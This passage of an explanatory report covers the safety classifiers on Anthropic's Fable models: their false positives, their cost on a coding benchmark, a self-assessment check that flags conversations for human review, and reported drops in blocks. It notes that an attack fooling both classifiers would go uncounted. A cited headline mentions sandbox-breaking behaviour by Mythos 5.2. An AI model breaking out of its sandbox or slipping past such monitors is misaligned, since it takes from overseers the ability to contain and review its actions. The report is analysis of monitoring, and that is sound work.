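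Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic notes that Opus models completed most of the tasks on which the safeguards intervened, which probably lowered Fable's score. Fable 5.1's filters interrupted fewer coding sessions, but they still blocked nearly all the puzzle stories described earlier, so false positives remained common for some other requests.

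Anthropic also added a check that prompts the model after each answer to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. The check doesn't block anything. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it on Fable 5 in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

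A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that interrupts users, but it can be acceptable for monitoring. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Reviewers could start with the conversations the model rated most urgent. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, but they measured its detection rate against another classifier, so an attack that fooled both would not count as a miss.

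Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The classifiers still block authorised penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

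| Change | Reported reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Biology update, August | 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November | 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks, 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 |

If the successive reductions applied to the same traffic, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen to 16% of their earlier level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks to 9% (0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and traffic. The new July classifier had also increased false positives, so a later reduction would look larger if Anthropic measured it from that point.

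These reductions are relative, so they don't give the filter's false positive rate. A 60% reduction could mean that the filter now blocks 2% of harmless security requests instead of 5%, or 0.2% instead of 0.5%. The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from better classifiers, because blocks fall when a developer permits more kinds of request, as Anthropic did in September, or when the people who trigger the filter most often move to another product. Security and biology organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2, and those that Anthropic approves have less reason to send their requests through Fable's filters.
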